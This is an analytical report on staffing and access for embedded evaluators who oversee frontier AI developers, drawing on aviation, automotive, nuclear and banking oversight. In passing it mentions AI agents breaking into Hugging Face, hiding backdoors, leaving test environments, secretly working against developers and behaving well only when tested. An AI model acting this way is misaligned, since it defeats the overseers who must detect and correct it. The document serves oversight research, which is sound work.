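Two of METR's reviews of the August risk report show how much the terms can differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. The company made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions, but readers had to trust that Anthropic would not use its veto.

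The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November as part of an assessment for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

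This is a mildly encouraging sign that evaluators with deep access can still disagree with their host. But it came only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, so there had been little time for friendships or habits to form. Capture, if it happens, is more likely to appear after a year or two.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of the examiners whom regulators station at the largest banks. The two are more alike in their on-site presence and access than in their authority. Bank examiners can demand changes, but nothing in the published terms gives METR the power to stop a training run. Anthropic also chose METR, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners. Experts quoted by Reuters were concerned about Anthropic choosing its own evaluators, as OpenAI also does.

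Embedding also creates a security risk, because each additional person with access is another person attackers can target. In August METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. If the six evaluators work on Anthropic's computers and in its offices, they have less need to keep confidential material on METR's systems.

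### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire are research labs that develop ways to understand and test AI models. The terms below come mainly from the companies' announcements, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi.

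| Evaluator | People and time | What it will examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Unknown | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unknown |
| Transluce | Six weeks, then about eight weeks in early 2027 | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
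| Goodfire | Unknown | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. OpenAI hopes the assessors will find failures it had not anticipated. It describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded engagements to come.

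Apollo's assessment is the closest to the arrangement at Anthropic, at least in size. Its team will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke models to do this, that models haven't attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that people could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees the team may speak to, and that any follow-up on confidential matters must go through the company. OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has agreed not to withhold it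 just because it is unfavourable.

The rule for conversations is even stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that staff routinely ignore a certain alert. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records are unclear, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Evaluators on site learn many things in conversation that nobody has written down, so this rule could remove much of the benefit of being there.

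Apollo also has little time. If a newcomer works at half speed for six months, as assumed earlier, the assessment would end before anyone on the team reached full speed. The team's narrow task and its experience with deceptive models should shorten the learning period. But Apollo had argued in a post on 1 October that embedded evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify claims about scheming, according to a summary in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).

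METR's task at OpenAI is narrower than its task at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in one run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR can decide what to look for and how to test the model. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed task was smaller. OpenAI had also provisionally agreed to let METR test its monitoring again, but they had not settled the scope.

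Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for offering each assessor different terms and, in many cases, approving the individual members of the assessor's team. The magazine isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of its criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, for example, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

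That last omission is the most important difference from Anthropic, where METR can report on the company's practices as well as its models. An assessor who studies only a training run wouldn't discover that on-call staff lack the authority to stop an evaluation. OpenAI could fix this in the next phase without revealing more secrets about how it trains models.

### Can six people audit a laboratory?

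Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doesn't think it helps. In comments published by Global Security Mag the day after Anthropic's announcement, he pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six evaluators with the same access as an employee also receive as many documents as an employee does. Krell expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up and to leave some things unreviewed.

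Anthropic's own numbers support him if the evaluators try to check everything. Its systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. If each took ten minutes to read, six people working 40 hours a week would need well over a year to read one week's transcripts.

But they could quickly answer a narrower question, such as whether the automated review discards cases that people should see. Reading the sample of 300 discarded transcripts from the earlier example would take them 50 hours. They could then spend an hour on each of the about 50 cases that reach a person every week, and both jobs together would take less than half of the team's week.

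METR's tests of monitoring systems addressed narrow questions that needed few people. One person at Anthropic and two at OpenAI each had three weeks, and they found new weaknesses at both companies. A small team can produce convincing results in this kind of test because one successful attack is enough to show that a monitor is flawed.

Showing that a system is safe is much harder for a small team. If two people attack a monitor for three weeks and fail, a third person might succeed in the fourth week. Krell has seen a similar problem in security audits, where two auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to check but learn little about the rest. Six people can therefore audit part of a laboratory, as long as they say which part and the company doesn't present the result as an assessment of the whole laboratory.

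Apollo's agreement at least makes this possible, because the reports will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Its six people would also have about 520 working days between them if they work full time, compared with 18 days on site for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach. That is much more time for four related questions, but six people would still be a small team for an open-ended audit of OpenAI.

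Krell suggests judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. The evaluators' workload seems a better guide to how many are needed than capability alone. If the company ran twice as many agents and they misbehaved at the same rate, the evaluators could still read a random sample of the same size, but they would have twice as many serious incidents to investigate.

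### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn the most from employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

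Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

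Balesni gave a similar account. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

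OpenAI rejects this version of events. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It has not said publicly what else they did. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

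Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to explain confidential systems to evaluators has many chances to break a confidentiality rule, and a company that finds him troublesome may enforce the rule more strictly.

The dismissals could affect oversight even if OpenAI was justified. The researchers said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely, and Wang warned that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. An engineer who reads this may give an evaluator only answers that a manager has approved. The evaluator would still have a desk and a laptop, but would lose much of the local knowledge they were meant to provide.

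Clear written rules on what employees may share would protect both sides, since employees could check them before a meeting and the company could point to the relevant rule if an employee broke one. In October METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with their staff. Under the November agreement, Apollo can interview only people OpenAI selects. A nuclear plant worker can take a concern directly to the resident inspector, a government employee whose duties include receiving allegations.

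## What happened when regulators had to oversee software?

When the US aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, the office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the regulator's behalf. The office missed a fatal flaw in the plane's flight-control software, partly because it had too few specialists and partly because Boeing hadn't told it how the software worked. The US road-safety regulator had better access when it investigated sudden acceleration in Toyota cars. It borrowed a team from NASA that could read all the source code, but the team still couldn't prove the software was safe.

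### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is software in the 737 MAX's flight control computer. Boeing added it because the larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. In those conditions, MCAS moves a surface on the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, a reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it, although the plane had two.

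In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The Lion Air plane had developed the same fault on its previous flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain recorded some warnings in the maintenance log but not this remedy, so the next crew didn't know about it.

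The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for checking the software, but it delegated much of the work to the regulated firm's own employees, who carried out checks on the agency's behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate this way because it gives them access to far more expertise than they could employ.

The best account of the FAA's staffing is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It counted 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office, including 18 working-level engineers and six senior engineers. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 33 people for each person in the FAA office.

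That ratio exaggerates the shortage, since the 1,500 people at Boeing were doing some of the FAA's work. It is more worrying that the office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. These staff had to approve the documents that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing and audit the Boeing employees who did the delegated work. Some of them were new engineers with little experience of judging whether a plane is safe to fly.

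The FAA initially delegated approval of about 40 percent of the project's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the plane met the rules. It delegated more as the project went on, including the review of safety documents related to MCAS, which it had planned to do itself.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. On staffing, it concluded only that 24 engineers "may not be sufficient", and it couldn't establish how many were beginners.

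### What Boeing didn't tell the FAA

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. During flight tests, the company extended the software to low speeds, where planes fly much more often, and made it more aggressive. Boeing didn't update some of the certification documents to describe the change.

The FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes from earlier models were significant, and Boeing didn't list MCAS as one of them. Boeing's engineers didn't consider the software new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the details stayed in Boeing's internal files.

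*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that FAA test pilots knew about the change in the summer of 2016, and that Boeing mentioned it in briefings that played down its importance. But the knowledge didn't reach everyone who needed it. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that the agency didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

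The FAA's engineers questioned Boeing about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the plane entered service. They concluded that Boeing's safety assessment didn't explain the software well enough for an independent reviewer to fully understand how it worked. Managers were still reviewing their report when a second 737 MAX crashed.

This is good evidence that more people reading the same documents would not have been enough. By January 2019 the engineers knew which system to examine and had strong reason to examine it carefully, yet the assessment still didn't explain the system to them. A larger office could still have helped by keeping the review of the MCAS documents in-house and asking those questions in 2016.

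Extra staff would have been even less likely to discover what Boeing did not disclose. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA and had no legal duty to do so.

The House committee found that in 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Colleagues at Boeing dismissed some of his concerns and didn't thoroughly investigate others, and he didn't pass them on to the FAA.

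Boeing's procedures discouraged delegated engineers from contacting the FAA directly. The engineers had to try to solve a problem internally first. They could contact the FAA only to understand a documented way of meeting its rules, and they had to give Boeing's delegated organisation a summary of the conversation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of undue pressure on these engineers. Delegation had given the FAA 1,500 more reviewers, but the agency couldn't count on hearing what they found. Apollo Research could have a similar problem at OpenAI, because OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's evaluators may interview.

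### Skills the FAA lacked

The FAA had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people use and respond to machines. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a serious gap, because Boeing was relying on pilots to correct any failure of MCAS.

A faulty sensor triggered MCAS and also set off several other warnings, which could distract the crew from the movement of the tail. Boeing had carried over its assumptions about pilots' reactions from earlier planes, and nobody fully tested how much work the crew would face once MCAS was added. A software engineer could have checked every line of MCAS without discovering the danger, because it came from what a busy pilot would fail to notice.

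The FAA also needed people to look at the aircraft as a whole. Its rules for updated models require a check of the parts that change and the areas they affect, but not an analysis of every interaction across the aircraft. Boeing split its safety analysis of MCAS across documents and never assessed the complete function.

The official reviews found that Boeing and the FAA had broadly followed the certification process. Another 20 FAA engineers applying the same process might have checked more parts without asking how the parts worked together, so the rules had to change as well as the staff.

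Even large expert teams can lack a necessary skill. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had a chair and 28 members, who met for a total of four weeks. Part of its task was to consider whether the design was suitable for maintenance, but it couldn't reach a conclusion because nobody on the team was a maintenance expert.

### When managers overrule experts

In some cases, FAA managers sided with Boeing over the agency's own specialists. Several career officials told the House committee about designs on Boeing planes that these specialists considered potentially unsafe and in breach of FAA rules. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and these disputes weren't necessarily about MCAS. However, an internal FAA survey also found that many employees in the agency's safety organisation thought senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

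More experts would not have changed those decisions unless they also had more authority. The delay at Silicon Valley Bank had a similar cause, since supervisors had found serious weaknesses long before anyone forced the bank to act.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the EU and Canada had acted. It then reviewed the faults in MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, including its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the tail (FAA, 2022). The agency also set up an independent team of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

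Congress passed a law in December 2020 that required changes at the FAA and more staff for the division that oversees Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2021). The Inspector General made 14 further recommendations, including a process for manufacturers to report changes to their safety assessments. The FAA accepted all 14 but set a target date almost five years away for acting on many of them. It was also creating an office to protect delegated engineers from pressure.

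These changes address staffing, information and independence separately, which seems right given how the failure happened, but they may not prevent a company from influencing its regulator. While the FAA was deciding whether to let the plane fly again, it ran simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, which were meant to correct one of the original mistakes. Everyone involved knew by then how much the tests mattered, yet an investigation by Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced them.

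### The Toyota investigation

Toyota introduced electronic throttle control in the Camry in the 2002 model year. Until then, a mechanical linkage had connected the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which lets air into the engine. In the new system, sensors measure the pedal's position and a computer opens the throttle. Some drivers reported that their cars sped up without their input, and many said the brakes hardly helped.

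The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, examined its complaints, warranty data and crash investigations. In 2010 it also asked NASA engineers to find out whether the electronics could be causing unintended acceleration. The National Academies describe NHTSA's report as its most comprehensive on the subject in more than 20 years. A regulator that rarely needs such a detailed study has good reason to borrow the people to do it.

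NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists 33 specialists, including contractors, who worked on software, electronics, electromagnetic interference, human factors and how electrical parts fail. The study took about ten months. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had fewer engineers for five aircraft programmes, although it worked on them for years.

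The team also had the access that the FAA lacked. Toyota let it examine the design and more than 280,000 lines of source code, and answered its questions in several meetings. NHTSA provided six cars it had bought from owners who had complained. The engineers searched the code with automated tools, built models of the software and checked them against real components. They also exposed the cars to much stronger electromagnetic interference than certification requires. The interference made some engines slow down or stall, but never speed up.

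NASA found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings that drivers described. It identified two ways in which they theoretically could without leaving an error code:

- Two particular electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a driver pressing the pedal.
- A software fault in the main processor could open the throttle without being caught by the system that monitors it.

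The engineers found part of the first scenario in a real car, where a tin whisker, a tiny growth of metal, had caused a short circuit in the pedal and left the car vulnerable to a second fault. If such faults were common, many would have left error codes, but Toyota's warranty records didn't show that pattern. The engineers also searched the code for a path to the second scenario and found none.

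### What NASA couldn't rule out

NASA wrote that modern vehicles are too complex for any reasonable amount of testing to prove that their software has no errors, so the lack of proof of a fault "does not vindicate the system".

The problem was especially hard to investigate because it was so rare. NASA estimated that drivers reported about one case a year for every 100,000 vehicles. By the sampling rule for rare misbehaviour, investigators would need to watch 300,000 cars for a year to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. With six ordinary cars, that would take 50,000 years. Cars whose owners had complained might be more likely to have a fault, but the team could not reliably reproduce the large throttle openings in any of the Toyotas it examined.

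The engineers therefore studied how the system could fail instead of waiting for a failure. But they couldn't observe everything inside the engine computer while it was running, and they didn't study possible timing faults in detail. They also didn't evaluate Toyota's procedures for managing hazards, which limited what they could conclude about the company.

A larger team could have tested more combinations of faults, but it would have faced the same difficulty. A better record of what each car did before an incident might have helped more. The event recorder in the team's main test model, the 2005 Camry, didn't save data from before a crash.

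Complaints were a poor guide to how often unintended acceleration occurred. NASA found that reports rose when the problem received publicity, but it found no consistent rise when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. A regulator that sent investigators wherever complaints increased could end up assigning them to the most publicized problems instead of the most dangerous ones.

The Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, announced that the two agencies had found no electronic cause. It attributed the dangerous cases to pedals that stuck or were trapped by objects such as floor mats. NHTSA then considered requiring event recorders in all passenger vehicles, along with brakes that override the accelerator. Both would be useful whether or not the electronics were at fault. The agency also planned to research the reliability of electronic controls, which might make it less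 dependent on borrowed engineers next time.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agencies reached their conclusions. Borrowed experts can give a regulator an independent opinion, but outsiders can't check that opinion unless they can see enough of the evidence.

### Burmese-speaking moderators at Facebook

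Companies also need people to oversee what their software spreads. Facebook uses software to choose which posts to show people, and moderators to decide which to remove. In Myanmar in 2014 and 2015, users were posting hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, while Facebook had only a handful of reviewers who could read Burmese.

Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes about five full-time employees, so a handful of people can barely cover one. Facebook had many other moderators, but they couldn't help with Burmese posts because they couldn't read them.

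Reviewers also needed to know the country's politics. The Burmese word "kalar" is often a slur against Muslims, but it also appears in the ordinary name for a chickpea. A translation or a list of banned words can easily confuse the two uses. Facebook had no office in Myanmar where its staff might have learned the difference, so it had to hire people who already understood the context or work closely with local groups.

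In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh. The following year, Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence, and hired dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. No one can say how much violence they would have prevented had Facebook hired them earlier, because the army and others had many other ways to spread hatred.

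The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. A single total could hide the fact that a platform with thousands of moderators has almost none for Maltese. The published figures still wouldn't show a shortage of Burmese speakers, because Burmese isn't an official EU language.

### Which failures would more staff have prevented?

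The table lists the change that would most likely have helped with each failure. These entries are judgements, since nobody can rerun the cases with a different team.

| Failure | Most useful change |
|---|---|
| The FAA handed the MCAS safety documents to Boeing | More experienced engineers |
| Nobody fully tested how pilots would cope with MCAS and several warnings at once | Human factors specialists |
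| The FAA didn't know about the slow reaction in Boeing's simulator | A legal duty to disclose test results |
| A Boeing employee's concerns didn't reach the FAA | Direct contact, with protection from reprisals |
| FAA managers overruled their own experts | More authority for the experts |
| NASA couldn't rule out a fault in Toyota's electronics | Better records from the cars |
| Facebook missed hate speech in Burmese | More reviewers who knew the language and politics |

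Hiring more staff is the main remedy for three of the seven failures, and in all three the new staff would have needed specific knowledge. But the causes were related. An FAA engineer with more time might have asked Boeing for the missing test results, and one with more experience might have known that such tests existed. It is also easier to withhold information from an understaffed regulator, because its staff have less time to notice what is missing.

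Suppose the FAA had been able to hire ten more people for its Boeing office before it approved the 737 MAX. Ten engineers would have doubled the technical staff on each aircraft programme from two to four. For about the same cost, the FAA might have done better to hire seven engineers and three human factors specialists, and to require Boeing to report every major change to a safety-critical system directly to them. Someone whose job was to think about pilots would then have been much more likely to hear about MCAS.

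## How far does evidence from physical industries and banking apply to frontier AI?

Evidence from factories, nuclear plants and banks is a good guide to what AI overseers need, such as the authority to act and time to get to know a company, but a poor guide to how many overseers each company needs. Unlike a factory, an AI model can run in thousands of places, change within weeks and do harm that nobody records. Banks fall between the two because their product is largely information, yet regulators still assign whole teams to single banks.

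### When nuclear inspectors worked from home

Resident inspectors work at nuclear plants partly because someone has to look at the pumps and pipes in person. At an AI company, overseers mostly need agents' records, code and test results, which they could read from anywhere. If even nuclear inspectors can work well from home, AI evaluators may not need to work on site.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a partial test of this. From spring 2020, resident inspectors visited each US nuclear plant about once every three workdays instead of every workday. Inspectors from regional offices postponed many visits or did part of the work remotely. According to the NRC's *Initial Report on Challenges, Lessons Learned and Best Practices* (2021), resident inspectors at all 59 sites could read the plant's records from home.

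The regulator then checked its data for March to November 2020, including emergency shutdowns, failures of safety systems, inspection findings and allegations from workers. It saw earlier trends continue, with no appreciable effect from the pandemic.

This is weaker evidence for remote inspection than it seems. Inspectors still visited every few days, and managers in one region warned that a change in oversight can take a long time to affect a plant. The number of findings also depends on how many faults inspectors notice. If a plant's faults rose from 100 to 125 while the share that inspectors noticed fell from 50 to 40 percent, they would report 50 faults both times and the plant would look no worse.

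*Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (2021), by the regulator's own Office of the Inspector General, concluded that the agency had adapted successfully, but called the effects of such changes on inspection outcomes "unclear and difficult to characterize". In 2020, inspectors left at least one procedure unfinished at 19 plants, including Davis-Besse. Most of the unfinished procedures involved work that inspectors can see only while a reactor is shut down for refuelling, so they couldn't catch up later that year.

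Similarly, an evaluator who misses an AI company's training run can examine it afterwards only if the company keeps the records and the intermediate versions of the model. By the time METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved.

After two years of experience with remote inspection, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still preferred to inspect in person. Its *Final Report for the Follow-On Review of the Lessons Learned, Best Practices* (2022) describes broad agreement that most inspections are most effective on site, and the NRC expected fully remote inspections to be suitable only rarely. Many team inspections during the pandemic had finished late because inspectors had trouble getting the information they needed, though the inspections took about the usual number of working hours.

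A foreign regulator told the review that its remote inspections had succeeded, but its staff suspected this was because the inspectors already knew the sites and the people. If so, the inspections relied on knowledge gained in person, which an evaluator who has never met an AI company's engineers would start without.

The resident inspectors wanted some remote work. In a mid-2020 survey, 98 percent of those who gave an opinion thought a resident could work from home at least eight hours a week and remain effective. Only about 40 percent of the staff surveyed replied, and they had an obvious interest in the answer. But their reasoning was sensible, since many did paperwork at home and used more of their time at the plant to look at equipment.

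They also agreed that the job could never be fully remote, partly because plant workers need to be able to talk to an inspector in private. This applies just as much to AI, since an engineer may be reluctant to say on a recorded video call that her team ignores certain alerts.

Another foreign regulator had some inspectors read documents in the office while colleagues at the plant looked into their questions the same day. This arrangement would work well for overseeing an AI company. Two evaluators could work beside the engineers while four others read records elsewhere, and they could rotate every few months.

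The pandemic also had slower effects. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Self-Assessment of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2022) attributes the regulator's worst results for 2021 to travel restrictions, which kept resident inspectors away from plants and made it harder for staff to maintain their qualifications. The NRC returned to its full inspection programme in May 2023.

### What banks suggest about being on site

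Regulators assign a dedicated supervisory team to each of the largest banks, whether or not the team works on site. Large banks are hard to understand, can get into trouble within days and can damage the whole economy. They are also few enough that a regulator can afford a team for each. Frontier AI companies are similar in all these respects, although the scale of the damage they could do is more disputed.

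This suggests that continuity and dedication matter more than working inside the company's offices. Continuity means that overseers receive information throughout the year instead of only at an annual inspection or a product launch. Dedication means that the same people keep working on one company, so they learn how it makes decisions. A team could have both while working from a nearby office.

Continuous oversight may be especially important for AI because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. An overseer who tests only finished products would miss what the model did in that time. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model.

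Some work should still happen on site. Examining a model's inner workings is safest on the company's own computers, and the pandemic evidence suggests that a team should get to know the staff in person before relying on video calls.

Banks and nuclear plants have dedicated overseers, but this doesn't prove that they need them. Governments may have responded to frightening accidents without working out which kind of oversight would prevent the most harm.

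### The case for supervising AI developers

Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments should oversee AI companies much as they oversee banks. He defines supervision as officials' power to obtain information that a company hasn't published, combined with the power to use their own judgement about what to do with it. METR has much of the power to obtain such information from Anthropic, but no power to decide what to do with it.

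Under his proposal, a law would require companies to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The companies would send regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more information or attend internal meetings. At first the supervisors might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a launch, require changes or even revoke a licence.

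Wills thinks supervision suits AI because detailed rules would soon be out of date. He accepts that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, and sees this as a reason to start with supervision. Officials could learn about the technology now and impose stricter demands only if the risks turned out to be real.

Wills acknowledges that officials might use such broad powers arbitrarily or become too friendly with the companies, and that companies might not know how to comply. His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal.

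Wills concludes that frontier AI passes the test. The last part of the test seems the least certain, because supervision works only if governments can hire people who understand the models. He hopes that the chance to serve the public and make important decisions will attract them, even though governments can't match companies' pay. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock are more pessimistic about regulation in general. They expect AI to be harder to regulate effectively than earlier new technologies, and point out that efforts to regulate those often fell short.

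### Models that change within weeks

A single inspection made Californian workplaces safer for at least five years. Such a lasting effect is plausible in a factory that keeps the same machines and managers. But an AI company that releases a new model every two months would release six between annual inspections, and each might need different safeguards.

One objection to dedicated teams is that their knowledge would go out of date too quickly to be worth the cost. Suppose an evaluator needs two weeks to learn how each new model behaves. With a release every two months, she would spend almost a quarter of her time catching up, and a team of six would do the work of four to five people.

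An overseer's knowledge of a company's people and procedures would last longer than her knowledge of a particular model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Overseers could also organise their work around companies, with a permanent team for each company and visiting specialists for each new model.

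### One model, copied everywhere

An inspector who finds a broken machine guard protects the workers at one factory, but a dangerous fault in an AI model may reach every customer on the same day. The Boeing 737 MAX had this problem on a smaller scale, because every plane carried the same flawed software.

Finding one fault in an AI model can protect every customer who uses it, and examining one copy of the model reveals a lot about the others. The number of evaluators therefore doesn't need to grow with the number of users. The number needed depends more on how many different models there are and how differently people use them, since a model with access to a company's servers can do things that the same model can't do in a chat window.

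Copying also makes overseers' mistakes more harmful, which is a reason to do more oversight before release and to be able to withdraw a model quickly. Withdrawal works only while the developer controls the copies, so it offers little protection if anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers.

There are also too few frontier AI companies for a similar statistical comparison. Researchers could measure the effect of inspections on injuries because they had hundreds or thousands of workplaces to compare. Suppose a regulator inspected three of six AI companies, chosen at random. Even if every inspected company had fewer incidents than every uninspected one, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

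Researchers could instead run an experiment inside a company, for example by giving extra human review to 1,000 randomly chosen agents out of 30,000 and counting how much more misbehaviour the reviewers caught. This would show whether extra reviewers help, but not whether a company behaves better when a regulator is watching.

### Harm that is hard to measure

The US workplace regulator can use injury records to make better choices about which sites to inspect. Overseers of frontier AI may not have comparable records, because an AI company might never discover that an agent had hidden a backdoor in its code, and some possible catastrophes have never happened.

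Serious nuclear accidents are rare too, so the nuclear regulator counts smaller events that might warn of one, such as emergency shutdowns. AI overseers could count how often agents leave their test environments and measure how long staff take to stop them. They would need to interpret the counts carefully, because a company that installed a better monitor would probably report more incidents.

AI also has no agreed measure of risk. Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency, which is how often they expect an accident to severely damage a reactor's fuel. Banks estimate Value at Risk, the loss they expect to exceed only rarely, such as on one trading day in 100. Both estimates can be badly wrong, but they give a company and its supervisor a common figure to debate.

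The lack of such a number strengthens the case for letting supervisors use their judgement, since lawmakers can't write a precise limit for something nobody can measure. But it also makes that judgement harder to check. A company can't easily show that an official was too cautious in delaying a launch, nor can the public easily show that she was too lenient in allowing one.

Nuclear regulators themselves have this problem when they oversee software. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) reports that two rounds of cybersecurity inspections since 2022 found hundreds of deficiencies at nuclear plants. That could mean the inspectors are skilled, the plants are poorly protected, or both. Brody's *NRC Inspector General Audits Agency's Cybersecurity; Identifies Staffing Issues* reports that the inspection programme lacks performance measures and has trouble finding staff. If an experienced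 regulator finds this difficult, a new AI regulator probably will too.

A further objection is that a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Factories can also tidy up before an announced visit, but they can't usually recognise every inspector. Overseers with continuous access can best address this problem by examining what the model does in ordinary work. If agents misbehaved in one of every 10,000 real tasks but in none of 100,000 tests, where the same rate would produce about ten cases, evaluators would have good reason to distrust the tests. This comparison fails if the model also hides its misbehaviour in ordinary use, or behaves well there because it suspects that someone is watching.

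### Few companies and plenty of records

A dedicated team for each company is practical only while few companies work at the frontier. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators were implicitly relying on having only a few leading companies to follow. If progress depended less on ever larger initial training runs, many more companies might reach the frontier. Assigning a team of 15 to 20, the size used for the largest US banks, to each of the 24 companies that signed the EU's code of practice would take 360 to 480 people. With that many companies, a regulator would have to reserve full teams for the most dangerous developers and check the others less often, as bank supervisors do.

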